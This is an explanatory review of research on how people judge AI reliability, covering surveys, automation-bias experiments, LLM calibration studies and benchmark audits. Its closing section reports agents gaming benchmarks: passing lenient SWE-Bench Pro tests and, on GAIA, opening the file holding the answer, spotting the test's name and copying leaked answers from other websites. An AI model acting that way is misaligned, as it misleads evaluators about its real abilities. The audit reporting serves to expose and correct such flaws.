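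Rebitschek and colleagues could compare respondents' estimates with real performance in two cases. They used AUC, the statistic that Jin and colleagues applied to confidence scores. For a credit score, AUC is the chance that the score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who pays. Schufa reports an AUC of 0.81 for its own score. The respondents' estimates implied an average of 0.80, but 45.5% of people thought the system clearly better than it is, and 33% thought it clearly worse. For COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, independent studies found an AUC of 0.68. The respondents' estimates implied 0.75, and 61% were too optimistic.

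According to the abstract, most respondents underestimated the algorithms' errors. That is true for COMPAS, but for credit scoring these optimists were only the largest group, not a majority. The method may understate respondents' optimism, though, because it uses each real system's AUC to assign it a single pair of error rates, and a scoring system with an AUC of 0.68 will usually make more mistakes than those rates imply at any single cut-off. Optimists tended to have more education, while people who overestimated the errors were more likely to have low incomes and spells of unemployment. The researchers suggest that educated people may have seen more exaggerated claims about AI, though they did not test this.

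Respondents in this survey demanded little more of algorithms than of human experts. They predicted about as many errors from experts as from algorithms. They accepted somewhat fewer from algorithms when the task was choosing job applicants, but there was no consistent difference across the domains. People over 29 would accept one or two more mistakes per hundred from a human than from an algorithm, while younger people would accept about four more from an algorithm. So the low figure of 5% to 7% mostly reflects a wish for fewer mistakes from both experts and algorithms.

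The interviewers' method also matters. They always asked for the estimate first, so someone who had just guessed 25 errors may have felt that the acceptable number should be smaller. Respondents could also give a low number without considering any trade-offs. They didn't have to choose between a tool with 5% errors in ten years and one with 15% now, or say how many extra false alarms they would accept to catch one more defaulter.

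People may not have realised what their own standards would mean in practice. On average, they wanted a credit score to catch 20 of the 21 people in every thousand who default, and they accepted it wrongly flagging 58 of the 979 who don't. Because defaults are so rare, a system that met those averages exactly would still be wrong about roughly three-quarters of the people it flagged.

The survey also predates ChatGPT and concerned systems that predict what a person will do, so applying the German figures to chatbots would be risky. People may forgive an error in such a prediction more readily than an invented fact in an answer, or perhaps less readily if someone loses a flat because of it.

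### What patients and medical staff would accept

People want AI to be closer to perfect in medicine, where a mistake can kill. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, mailed a questionnaire in 2025 to random samples of 500 Swedish physicians and 500 other adults. Each vignette described a task and how well people currently do it, then asked how many cases an AI should be allowed to get wrong. In one, a nurse assessing patients with chest pain refers 84 of the 100 who need emergency care. Physicians wanted an AI to refer at least 95 of them, and the general public wanted it to refer all 100.

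The public's figure of zero missed cases is presumably a median, because an average would be zero only if every respondent had allowed no misses. The University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* says that "many" members of the public wanted no missed cases. Respondents were much less strict about false alarms. The nurse refers 66 of every 100 patients who don't need emergency care, and both groups would let the AI refer 50. Rasmus Arvidsson points out that it is easy to build an AI that never misses a serious disease, since it can simply call everyone sick. It is harder to build what the respondents wanted, a tool that beats the nurse on both kinds of error.

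Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, so the results for the Swedish public rest on about 155 people. Those with strong views on medical AI may have been more likely to reply. Nobody was asked how accurate a new nurse should be, so the answers about AI can't be compared with expectations of humans. If the public would also want nurses to catch all 100 emergencies, its answer reflects how seriously people take chest pain more than what they expect of AI in particular.

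A small Danish survey found that hospital staff would accept fewer errors from AI than from humans. A radiology department in Copenhagen had begun using an AI tool to diagnose osteoarthritis from knee X-rays, and the tool misclassified the first patient. This prompted the team to ask colleagues at a morning conference how often people, and then AI models, may make mistakes in this work. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, report that the 44 staff counted would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from humans and 6.8% from AI.

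The team left out one other colleague, who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, narrowing the gap but not closing it. The staff all worked in one department, included secretaries as well as radiologists, and answered the question about humans first, so the survey is weak evidence of what health workers in general think. It is more interesting as an example of what would happen if such standards were applied. The tool had an error rate of 13% in an earlier test, far too high for the AI standard. Human readers in a research setting had disagreed with experts in 10% to 14% of cases, so many of them would have failed that standard too, and some would have failed the looser one for humans.

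Interviews help explain why people might draw the distinction. Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024), in *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, spoke to 16 women at a Stockholm hospital that was then testing AI in breast cancer screening. The women would forgive a radiologist for missing a cancer much more readily than they would a machine, because humans make mistakes. Most expected technology in health care to make no mistakes, and asked what the point of introducing it would be otherwise. "It should be a hundred percent," said one. A few disagreed, saying neither people nor AI can always be right.

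The interviews show that someone can demand perfection from AI without predicting it. Many of the same women doubted that AI could find every cancer, particularly in dense breast tissue. They also preferred a sensitive setting that would call back more healthy women, even after the interviewer had explained the extra worry. This is consistent with the tolerance for false alarms among respondents to the Swedish survey. Only 16 of the 63 women invited volunteered, so the interviews can't show how common these views are in Sweden.

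Specialists tend to ask for less than perfection. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said that an AI system's error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist. This standard is stricter than matching the average dermatologist, but a human can meet it. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview studies, found that every group considered high accuracy essential but that views on the minimum varied. Some people wanted AI to work "flawlessly", while some researchers became suspicious when a system's results looked too good.

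### How safe a driverless car must be

Driverless cars offer a clearer comparison because people know that human drivers crash. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies with 4,566 Americans. In the first, they asked half the participants how much safer than the average driver a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. The other half answered the same question about a human taxi driver with a known safety record. The scale ran from 0%, meaning as many accidents as the average driver, to 100%, meaning none.

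Only 11% of participants would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than average. Much of this caution came from people's opinion of their own driving. The median participant believed that 66% of accidents would be prevented if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated their own driving highly also demanded the most safety from the car. That demand makes sense for a driver who really is much safer than average, because switching to a car that is only slightly safer than average would increase their risk, but few of these drivers can be as good as they think.

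Some of the caution is about machines, however. On average, participants in the third study wanted a human taxi driver to be safer than 68% of drivers, and a driverless taxi to be safer than 79%. The researchers told half of them that most people overrate their own abilities, including driving. Those participants lowered their rating of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also required less safety from human taxi drivers, but almost as much as before from driverless taxis.

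A few people in the second study (19) said they would ride in a driverless car even if it were among the least safe drivers in the country, but only one person said that of a human driver.

Other surveys have found similar results, with different numbers. Security Magazine's *Survey Says Self Driving Cars Should Reduce Traffic Fatalities* describes 2018 research in which the public wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, equivalent to preventing 75% to 80% of deaths. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), which reviews this literature, says that matching human safety is far from enough for public acceptance. It adds that researchers have mostly asked how risky people find self-driving vehicles, and seldom how risky they find the drivers around them. Pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer from other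 people's driving, viewed self-driving vehicles more favourably than motorists did.

These standards are strict, but they allow for accidents. The outright refusals come from questions that don't mention a safety record. When YouGov polled 1,002 American adults in August 2025, 53% said they would not be comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances, and 78% would choose a human driver if cost and convenience were equal. Respondents weren't told in that choice that the driverless taxi would crash less often, so their preference may reflect unfamiliarity, dislike or concern for taxi drivers' jobs as much as a belief about accidents.

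Nearly all of these answers are hypothetical. Only 5% of American adults had ridden in a driverless car by February 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that people's real behaviour could differ a lot from their survey answers, and mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who relaxed soon after getting in and then perhaps trusted the car too much. Such passengers may not be reckless, since IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers.

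### Should machines have to meet a stricter standard?

Two of the women in Stockholm gave a good reason for accepting a lower error rate from AI than from radiologists. They said that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited harm, while the errors of an AI system would be systematic. The stricter standard for AI is therefore not necessarily a bias that psychologists should correct.

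Suppose a program and a large group of radiologists miss the same proportion of cancers. If the program has a blind spot for one kind of tumour, it will miss that kind at every hospital that uses it, and it may miss the same woman's cancer again at her next screening. Radiologists have different blind spots, so the next one to look might see it. This is the problem of shared causes again, and an average error rate does not show it. Lenskjold and colleagues add that regulators usually approve medical AI in a "locked" form. A locked program gives the same result for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one, whereas a junior doctor would have learned something by then.

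A shared cause also has an advantage, because engineers who find the fault can correct it everywhere with one update, whereas a hospital has to retrain its doctors one at a time. So the argument's strength depends on how quickly someone notices the fault. A wide safety margin seems sensible for a program that reads a million scans before anyone compares its results with later diagnoses, but the margin can be smaller if the hospital checks a sample every week.

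Another argument concerns responsibility. When a radiologist makes a serious mistake, a patient can complain about a particular person, who may have to explain it or lose a licence. A program can't be held responsible like this. The women mostly held the doctor responsible for whatever the AI did, and one of them said, "We can't blame the technology." That works while a doctor is there to check. If the program worked alone, its owner or maker would have to answer for it. Cutting mistakes from 5% to 1% would spare some patients but do little to settle who is responsible for the mistakes that remain.

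Another reason is that a new system's error rate is uncertain. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate that driverless cars would have to drive billions of miles before anyone could reliably measure a modest safety advantage. A passenger who wants to be reasonably sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver might therefore want its early results to look much better than a human driver's. This justifies asking for a margin at first, but the margin should shrink as evidence accumulates.

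The reply to all these arguments is that delay also causes deaths. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, models what would happen if driverless cars went on sale at different levels of safety. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020 and improve with use until they are about 90% safer by 2035. In another, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. In the model, the early cars save 1.1 million American lives by 2070 and the late ones save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 futures the researchers examined.

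The result assumes that cars improve faster when many people use them. If developers could learn as much from simulations or small test fleets, waiting would do less harm. Kalra also warns that a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and concludes that the right time to release the cars is probably when they are somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Even someone who thinks the public's standard is mistaken would therefore have to take it into account, because if people boycott a car that saves lives on average, releasing it early may save fewer lives than waiting. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse ran a driverless-vehicle company at the time, and says that this did not influence the work.

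*We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, a personal essay from May 2026, extends the reply to medicine. It puts the rate of diagnostic errors in primary care at 10% to 15%, and points out that patients also die because care comes too late. It argues that if the mere possibility of error rules out AI, it should rule out the existing system as well. This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't establish that chatbots give good advice. That would require knowing their error rate on the same patients, with the same information and the same follow-up. Follow-up matters because a family doctor who gets a diagnosis wrong can examine the patient again the next week.

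Some tools are also worth having even if they are no better than people. The introduction to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes that even modest accuracy can save staff time and widen access to care. Lenskjold and colleagues expect a shortage of radiologists and ask whether a slightly less accurate machine would be acceptable if it freed radiologists for harder cases. They answer the question in their title with "not necessarily". A department with no backlog might reasonably reach a different conclusion from one where patients wait months for a scan.

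Much of the disagreement disappears when AI works with a human. Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Even then, 81% wanted both, 14% wanted only the human and 3% wanted only the AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, saw this as a sign of low trust in AI. It may equally be good sense, because two readers who miss different things can catch more than the better one alone. In the trial under way at the Stockholm hospital, a radiologist working with AI found more cancers than two radiologists did, and called back fewer women.

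Many people take the same view of other serious decisions. The Rutgers researchers asked what part AI should play in deciding who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or quicker medical treatment. For each decision, under 10% of respondents would leave it to AI alone, and 45% to 54% would keep AI out entirely. A lower error rate might not change their minds if they object to having a machine decide.

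### Do people expect perfection, and do they act as if they did?

Surveys give little support to the idea that the public expects AI to be perfect, if "expects" means "predicts". Few Germans thought that algorithms never err, and few Americans choose the most trusting answer available. But people who know that a tool makes mistakes can still be badly wrong about how reliable it is. Surveys better support the claim that many people underestimate particular systems' errors, as most of the Germans did with COMPAS.

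It has more support as a claim about what people demand, mainly in medicine and mainly for errors that leave someone untreated. Even there, the Swedes who wanted no missed emergencies accepted many false alarms. Elsewhere, people typically ask for a low error rate or a clear improvement on humans. The surveys rarely made people choose, so it is unknown whether they would insist on these standards if that meant a longer wait or a higher price.

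Polls can't show whether people *rely* on AI as if it were perfect. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% of adults had used AI to research topics that interested them, but only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time. At least 30% had therefore used it for research without that level of trust. This is a contradiction only if they believed what they read, though Chetan Jaiswal, another Quinnipiac computer scientist, called it "striking". A person can sensibly use a chatbot without much trust, for example by asking it for a list of books on the Roman army and then looking them up in a library. The poll would not distinguish that person from someone who copied a drug dose from a chatbot without checking it.

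In Pew's survey, about 72% of people who had seen AI search summaries found them at least somewhat useful, while 46% had little or no trust in them. At least 18% must therefore hold both views. The survey doesn't show whether these people click through to the sources.

In a study for the BBC, Ipsos asked 2,000 UK adults about their reactions to AI summaries of the news. The study found a belief that machines make fewer mistakes than people. While 64% of respondents said that errors mattered, only 38% said they would question a summary. Readers who care about accuracy but see no reason to doubt a summary will not check it, and may never find out that it was wrong.

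Even the 38% is based on what people say they intend to do. They may believe that they check more than they do, or may give the answer that sounds responsible. They may also check the first few summaries carefully and stop after finding nothing wrong. When people rate their trust in "AI", they average over every tool and topic they can think of, but they decide whether to rely on each answer separately, often in a hurry. To measure reliance, researchers have to give people specific answers, some of them wrong, and record which ones they accept.

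## Experiments on how people judge an AI system's reliability

In tests of this kind, people often accept wrong answers. Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking *automation bias*. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) describes a study in which Kücking and colleagues asked 223 physicians and nurses to assess wounds for maceration, skin damage caused by moisture, with the help of an AI system's recommendation. A correct recommendation multiplied the odds of a correct assessment by about ten, which would raise a 50% chance of being right to 91%. A wrong recommendation made the staff significantly less accurate, though those with more years of experience were harder to mislead.

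Following wrong advice isn't always a bias. If a tool is usually better than a nurse at a judgement she finds hard, she will do best by following it, even though she will sometimes be wrong. Following wrong advice is a bias if she could have caught the mistake with a reasonable check.

### How an expectation of perfection can cause both trust and rejection

People also make the opposite mistake and ignore machines that would help them. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues studied both problems in three experiments with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Students with little experience of an automated aid thought it trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers told them why the aid might err. That explanation made them rely on the aid more, including when they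 shouldn't have.

Dzindolet and colleagues call the belief behind this pattern the *perfect automation schema*, a tendency to see machines as infallible. This one belief could make people both too trusting and too dismissive. Suppose a clerk thinks that her invoice reader either works perfectly or is broken. She puts the chance that it works at 90%, and thinks a broken one would get half of all invoices wrong, so her predicted error rate is 5%. After ten correct invoices in a row, it falls to about 1 in 18,000, and she has little reason to keep checking. If the tool had misread the first invoice instead, she would have concluded that it was broken, and her predicted error rate would have risen to 50%.

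A colleague also predicts 5% errors, but he sees them as a normal part of how the tool works. If he is as sure of this as someone who has already checked a hundred invoices, ten correct invoices would lower his estimate to about 4.5%, whereas an early mistake would raise it to about 6%. Both people would tell a pollster they expect 5% errors, but only the first would swing between relying on the tool blindly and rejecting it.

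Psychologists have found some evidence that people can expect a great deal of a machine and still forgive its mistakes. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that measures *high expectations* of automation separately from *all-or-none beliefs*, meaning the belief that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. The two were only weakly correlated, and only all-or-none beliefs predicted how much trust people lost after an error.

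Researchers have used the schema to explain both too much trust in automation and too little. *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* suggests that people commonly assume a machine is perfect until they have seen it work, and gives the example of early ChatGPT users who believed its invented references. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* uses the same idea to explain why people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation. Because the schema can explain opposite behaviour, it is hard to disprove unless researchers measure people's beliefs beforehand. Not everyone starts out expecting a machine to be perfect. In an online experiment with simulated X-rays, people trusted a human expert more than an AI system, and the AI system more than a human novice.

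### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on people rejecting algorithms. In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer and used application data to predict how real students had done relative to their classmates, as a percentile. A statistical model made the same predictions. Before the main task, participants either saw 15 of the model's predictions with the true results, made 15 of their own and saw the results, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus over ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

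The model would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so it missed more than four times in five, but the participants did worse, averaging $1.38. People who had seen the model's predictions rated their confidence in it at about 2.5 or 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 or 3.2 among those who hadn't. Seeing their own predictions fail didn't significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves. Those who had seen both the model's predictions and their own were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of people who saw both model and human predictions across the five studies had seen the model do better than the human.

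Dietvorst and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*. Their example is a driver who shrugs off his own bad choice of route but becomes reluctant to use a GPS after it makes the same mistake.

The experiments found a less general dislike of algorithms than the name suggests. Participants who had not seen the model's predictions were more confident in it than in themselves. Watching both forecasters also had a weaker effect on whether people rejected the model when the model's advantage was larger. In two further studies, participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The published test statistics imply that the correlation between having watched both forecasters and rejecting the model was 0.38 in the first study, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies. In the smaller airline study,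 the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model perform better. Participants in the airline studies came from an online platform instead of a university laboratory, so the model's larger advantage may not fully explain the weaker effect.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found by contrast that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. The two sets of results are compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues mostly found that people rejected algorithms after seeing errors, and most of their studies made the model compete with the participant's own judgement. When the human forecaster was a stranger, people were more willing to bet on the model.

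Participants in these experiments also faced an unusually stark choice, because they had to hand over every paid prediction to the algorithm or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Most people who use AI at work can adjust its output by editing a draft or correcting a field before they accept it.

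### How people judge a chatbot's answers

Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true result after each prediction. Chatbot users often get a fluent explanation instead, and may never learn whether the answer was right.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge whether a language model's answer is right. Users normally don't see the probability that a model assigns to its answer. In the first experiment, 122 Americans each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some were multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. The rest were trivia questions, with answers from GPT-4o mini. All three models have since been superseded.

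The participants were generally too confident in the answers. Their estimates matched the models' real accuracy less closely than the models' own probabilities did, which Steyvers and colleagues call the *calibration gap*. People were also worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones, which they call the *discrimination gap*. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the model's probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, little better than guessing. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not clearly better at telling the answers apart.

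The choice of questions explains part of the overconfidence. The researchers selected questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the set was unusually hard, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who had had good experiences with chatbots would naturally have guessed too high. Newer models would also get more of these questions right, which might justify the same level of confidence. The discrimination gap is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on how many answers are right overall.

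A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, and some answers had no explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people were judging the text by superficial cues. They also suspect that training makes the problem worse, because developers train models on the preferences of people, who tend to prefer longer answers.

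Participants who saw multiple-choice questions also gave their own answers, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Copying the model was therefore sensible for people who knew little about the subject and couldn't look anything up. Their overconfidence would have done more harm if they had been deciding whether to check an answer.

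### How seeing an answer changes accuracy and confidence

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which measured people's confidence before and after they saw a model's answer. The researchers recruited 1,364 people online and gave each of them ten yes/no questions, made by combining facts from Wikidata so that the questions were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Participants answered each question and estimated the chance that they were right, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates. They could then revise both the answer and the estimate. Before revising, one group got no help, another saw the answer of a randomly chosen model (GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, all since superseded), and the last saw the model's answer and its stated confidence.

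| | Answers correct, before and after | Average confidence, before and after | Overconfidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% | 4.0 points |
| Model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% | 8.7 points |
| Model's answer and confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% | 14.6 points |

Help from a model made people more accurate, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Compared with a group that got no help, their accuracy was 5.6 to 7 percentage points higher. Their overconfidence was 4.2 points higher if they saw only the model's answer and 7.6 points higher if they also saw the model's confidence. Showing the model's confidence didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

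The models were badly overconfident on these questions. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 94%, but it was right 68% of the time. Across all three models, confidence averaged about 92% and accuracy 70%. Participants who saw these confidence levels discounted them, but not nearly enough, and ended up 84.5% confident themselves. With the models' help, participants got 69% or 70% of answers right, about what they would have scored by copying the model every time.

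Seeing the model's answer mainly helped people who had been unsure. Among participants with below-median confidence in their first answer, it raised accuracy by 8.6 points and overconfidence by 7.0 points. Both changed little among more confident participants. When the model's stated confidence was only 80% to 90%, its answers didn't make people more accurate, but they still raised overconfidence by 13 points among people who saw only the answer. These participants couldn't tell that the answer was one of the model's weaker ones, which is another example of the discrimination gap.

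The starting level of overconfidence, about four points, is less certain than the changes. Sun and colleagues analysed 1,161 of the 1,364 participants, and those they excluded had given lower confidence ratings. Excluding them was probably reasonable, since confidence below 50% makes little sense on a yes/no question. With everyone included, however, the initial overconfidence was only between one and two points.

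### Guessing what else a model can do

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how users decide what to ask next after judging one answer. They asked participants to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

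Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers deliberately picked more pairs that were likely to. They then trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. An error on an easy question seemed especially informative, because a model that fails a basic question about colour looks unlikely to manage difficult chemistry. A correct answer to the same question shows very little.

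This reasoning is sensible for a human student, but language models have less predictable gaps. Meta's Llama 2, for example, correctly answered a question about how a rise in income would affect spending, but failed a basic arithmetic problem. It also solved a problem about football players swapping positions, but got an almost identical one wrong. People who saw the first answer in each pair became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

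Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can do worse in use when people overestimate what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users quickly learn to give the first model only arithmetic, and it never fails. They see the second do multivariable calculus and trust it with all three kinds of problem. If the three kinds are equally common, it fails a third of the time.

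The researchers then looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored how well people's predicted beliefs about each model matched its actual results, giving more weight to wrong answers as the stakes rose. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for a user who would rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely than not to be right, but lowest (0.379) for a user who required 99% confidence. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high.

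That ranking is much weaker evidence than the mathematical argument. The researchers calculated it from predicted beliefs and didn't observe anyone choosing tasks for a model. At the 99% setting, only 0.013 separated the best model from GPT-4. The formula also adjusts for how many mistakes each model makes, so at the strictest setting it mostly measures how much people would trust a model on the questions it gets wrong, however few there are. Halving a model's mistakes would do little to improve its score. GPT-4's last place therefore doesn't show that its users would meet more errors than users of the weaker models. All eight models are now out of date, and their successors may have different gaps.

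### Accuracy figures, worded uncertainty and warnings

One apparent remedy is to tell people how accurate the system is. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments on this, in which a total of 3,793 people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. A model also made a prediction each time. In the first experiment, the researchers told different groups that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, though its accuracy on the task was 80% for all of them. Tajima, who read the results off the published charts, puts agreement with the model at about 75% in the group told 60% and about 82% in the group told 95%, a difference of only seven percentage points, even though the stated error rate was eight times higher in the group told 60%.

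People don't respond much to real differences in accuracy either. In a later experiment by Lu and Yin with 466 people, participants agreed with 64.2% of the predictions from a model that was right half the time, and 66.4% of those from a model that was right 80% of the time. Some of that agreement doesn't reflect reliance on the model, because people would have made many of the same predictions unaided.

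Seeing an accuracy figure can affect people's trust in a model more than the figure's value does. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes an experiment in which people tried to detect deception with help from a model. The model was about 87% accurate, but the researchers told some participants a lower figure. Trust fell only slightly as the stated accuracy dropped from 87% to 50%. People told that the model was 50% accurate still followed it more than people who got no figure, though 50% is no better than guessing. Perhaps any percentage makes a system seem carefully tested. The effect disappeared when the researchers also explained the 50% as a frequency, which suggests that some people hadn't thought about what the percentage meant.

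Yin and colleagues found that the effect of a model's stated accuracy can change once people have seen how accurate the model is in practice. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) also tested the effect of a model's confidence in each prediction. People's willingness to follow the model generally depended more on its stated and observed accuracy than on its confidence, especially after they had seen it perform.

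In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, explanations began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and people were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed more certainty. The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal probability, by keeping only the judgements in which the two happened to match. No participant actually used such a system. Both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap narrowed. People's own answers didn't improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them the correct one.

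Sun and colleagues' participants, by contrast, became more overconfident when they saw the model's confidence. This is probably because Sun and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence, whereas Steyvers and colleagues took it from the models' internal probabilities. People responded to the information in both experiments, but it was misleading in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

Some newer models give better estimates of their own accuracy when asked. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, the latest from 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models were on average 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on the easiest. In one test, they had to guess a person's age at death to within a set number of years. At the narrowest margin, their average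 confidence was 34%, but their chance of being right was 10%. Over all the margins, however, models that reason at length before answering were on average 53.5% confident and right 54.2% of the time. The other models were about 14 percentage points too confident. A confidence display that misled people in Sun and colleagues' experiment might therefore work better with a newer model, at least on some tasks.

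The best way to present uncertainty may also differ between uses. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of gig drivers using an AI decision aid, found that different ways of describing uncertainty didn't affect trust and reliance uniformly. Drivers' intention to keep relying on the tool depended on how accurate they thought its estimates had been. Their trust scores added no significant information, which is another reason not to treat answers about trust as a measure of reliance.

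Most chatbots also carry a general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." This might reduce overconfidence by lowering people's confidence in every answer, but it can't help them tell good answers from bad ones, because it is the same for both. Users who see it hundreds of times may also stop noticing it. They still have to decide which information is important enough to check, and the participants in these experiments were poor at spotting the answers that most needed checking. A warning that appeared only on doubtful answers would be more useful, but it would require a way to identify those answers.

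## Audits of what benchmark scores measure

A model's benchmark scores can also mislead people who rely on them when they can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews the quality of benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in an October batch, Epoch verified one benchmark, judged three to be flawed, and lacked the information to reach a verdict on four others.

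### Faulty tasks and answer keys

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can cause correct work to be marked wrong. τ-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer service, had errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. If correct work was marked wrong on all 24, a perfect agent would score 52%, and an agent could score higher only by making the same mistakes as the key. Such errors also distort measures of safety and of how well agents predict their own failures. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that accompanies the work of Rabanser and colleagues, reports that both scores rose in almost every case on a subset of tasks without grading errors.

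A larger audit shows that faults can also push scores up. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model has to add to or change an existing program, and hidden tests then check the result. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and five software engineers separately reviewed each one. The ag
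 investigation found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Some of the hidden tests rejected working code because it lacked details that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The true number of broken tasks may be higher, because nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny.

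The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the engineers' count, only 66% of the tasks are sound, so the top model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14% of the benchmark (at least 8% by the other count). It may have passed them because the tests checked too little, because it guessed an unstated requirement, or because it had seen the original code. The 80.3% could therefore overstate or understate how often the model writes working code. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, since unfair tests lower its own models' scores, but it also reported the lenient tests and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

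OpenAI had given that advice after losing confidence in an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of those problems were flawed, but OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer meaningfully measured software skills. They could both be right, because OpenAI was partly objecting that models had already seen the material. A few faulty tasks also matter more as models improve. If a model scores 90% and 5% of the tasks are impossible, half of its failures are on tasks that no model could solve.

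### Leaked answers

GAIA is a set of questions that people find fairly simple, typically getting over 90% right, but that take an AI agent several steps. Many require it to browse the web or read an attached file. When the Princeton team audited the software that ran its agents, it found three ways for them to reach the answers:

- Each question was in a file that also contained the correct answer. The software passed on only the question, but the agent had access to the folder and could open the file itself.
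- The locations of the attachments included the name "GAIA", so an agent could work out which test it was taking.
- Other websites had copies of the questions and answers. In many cases, an agent went straight to one of them and looked the answer up.

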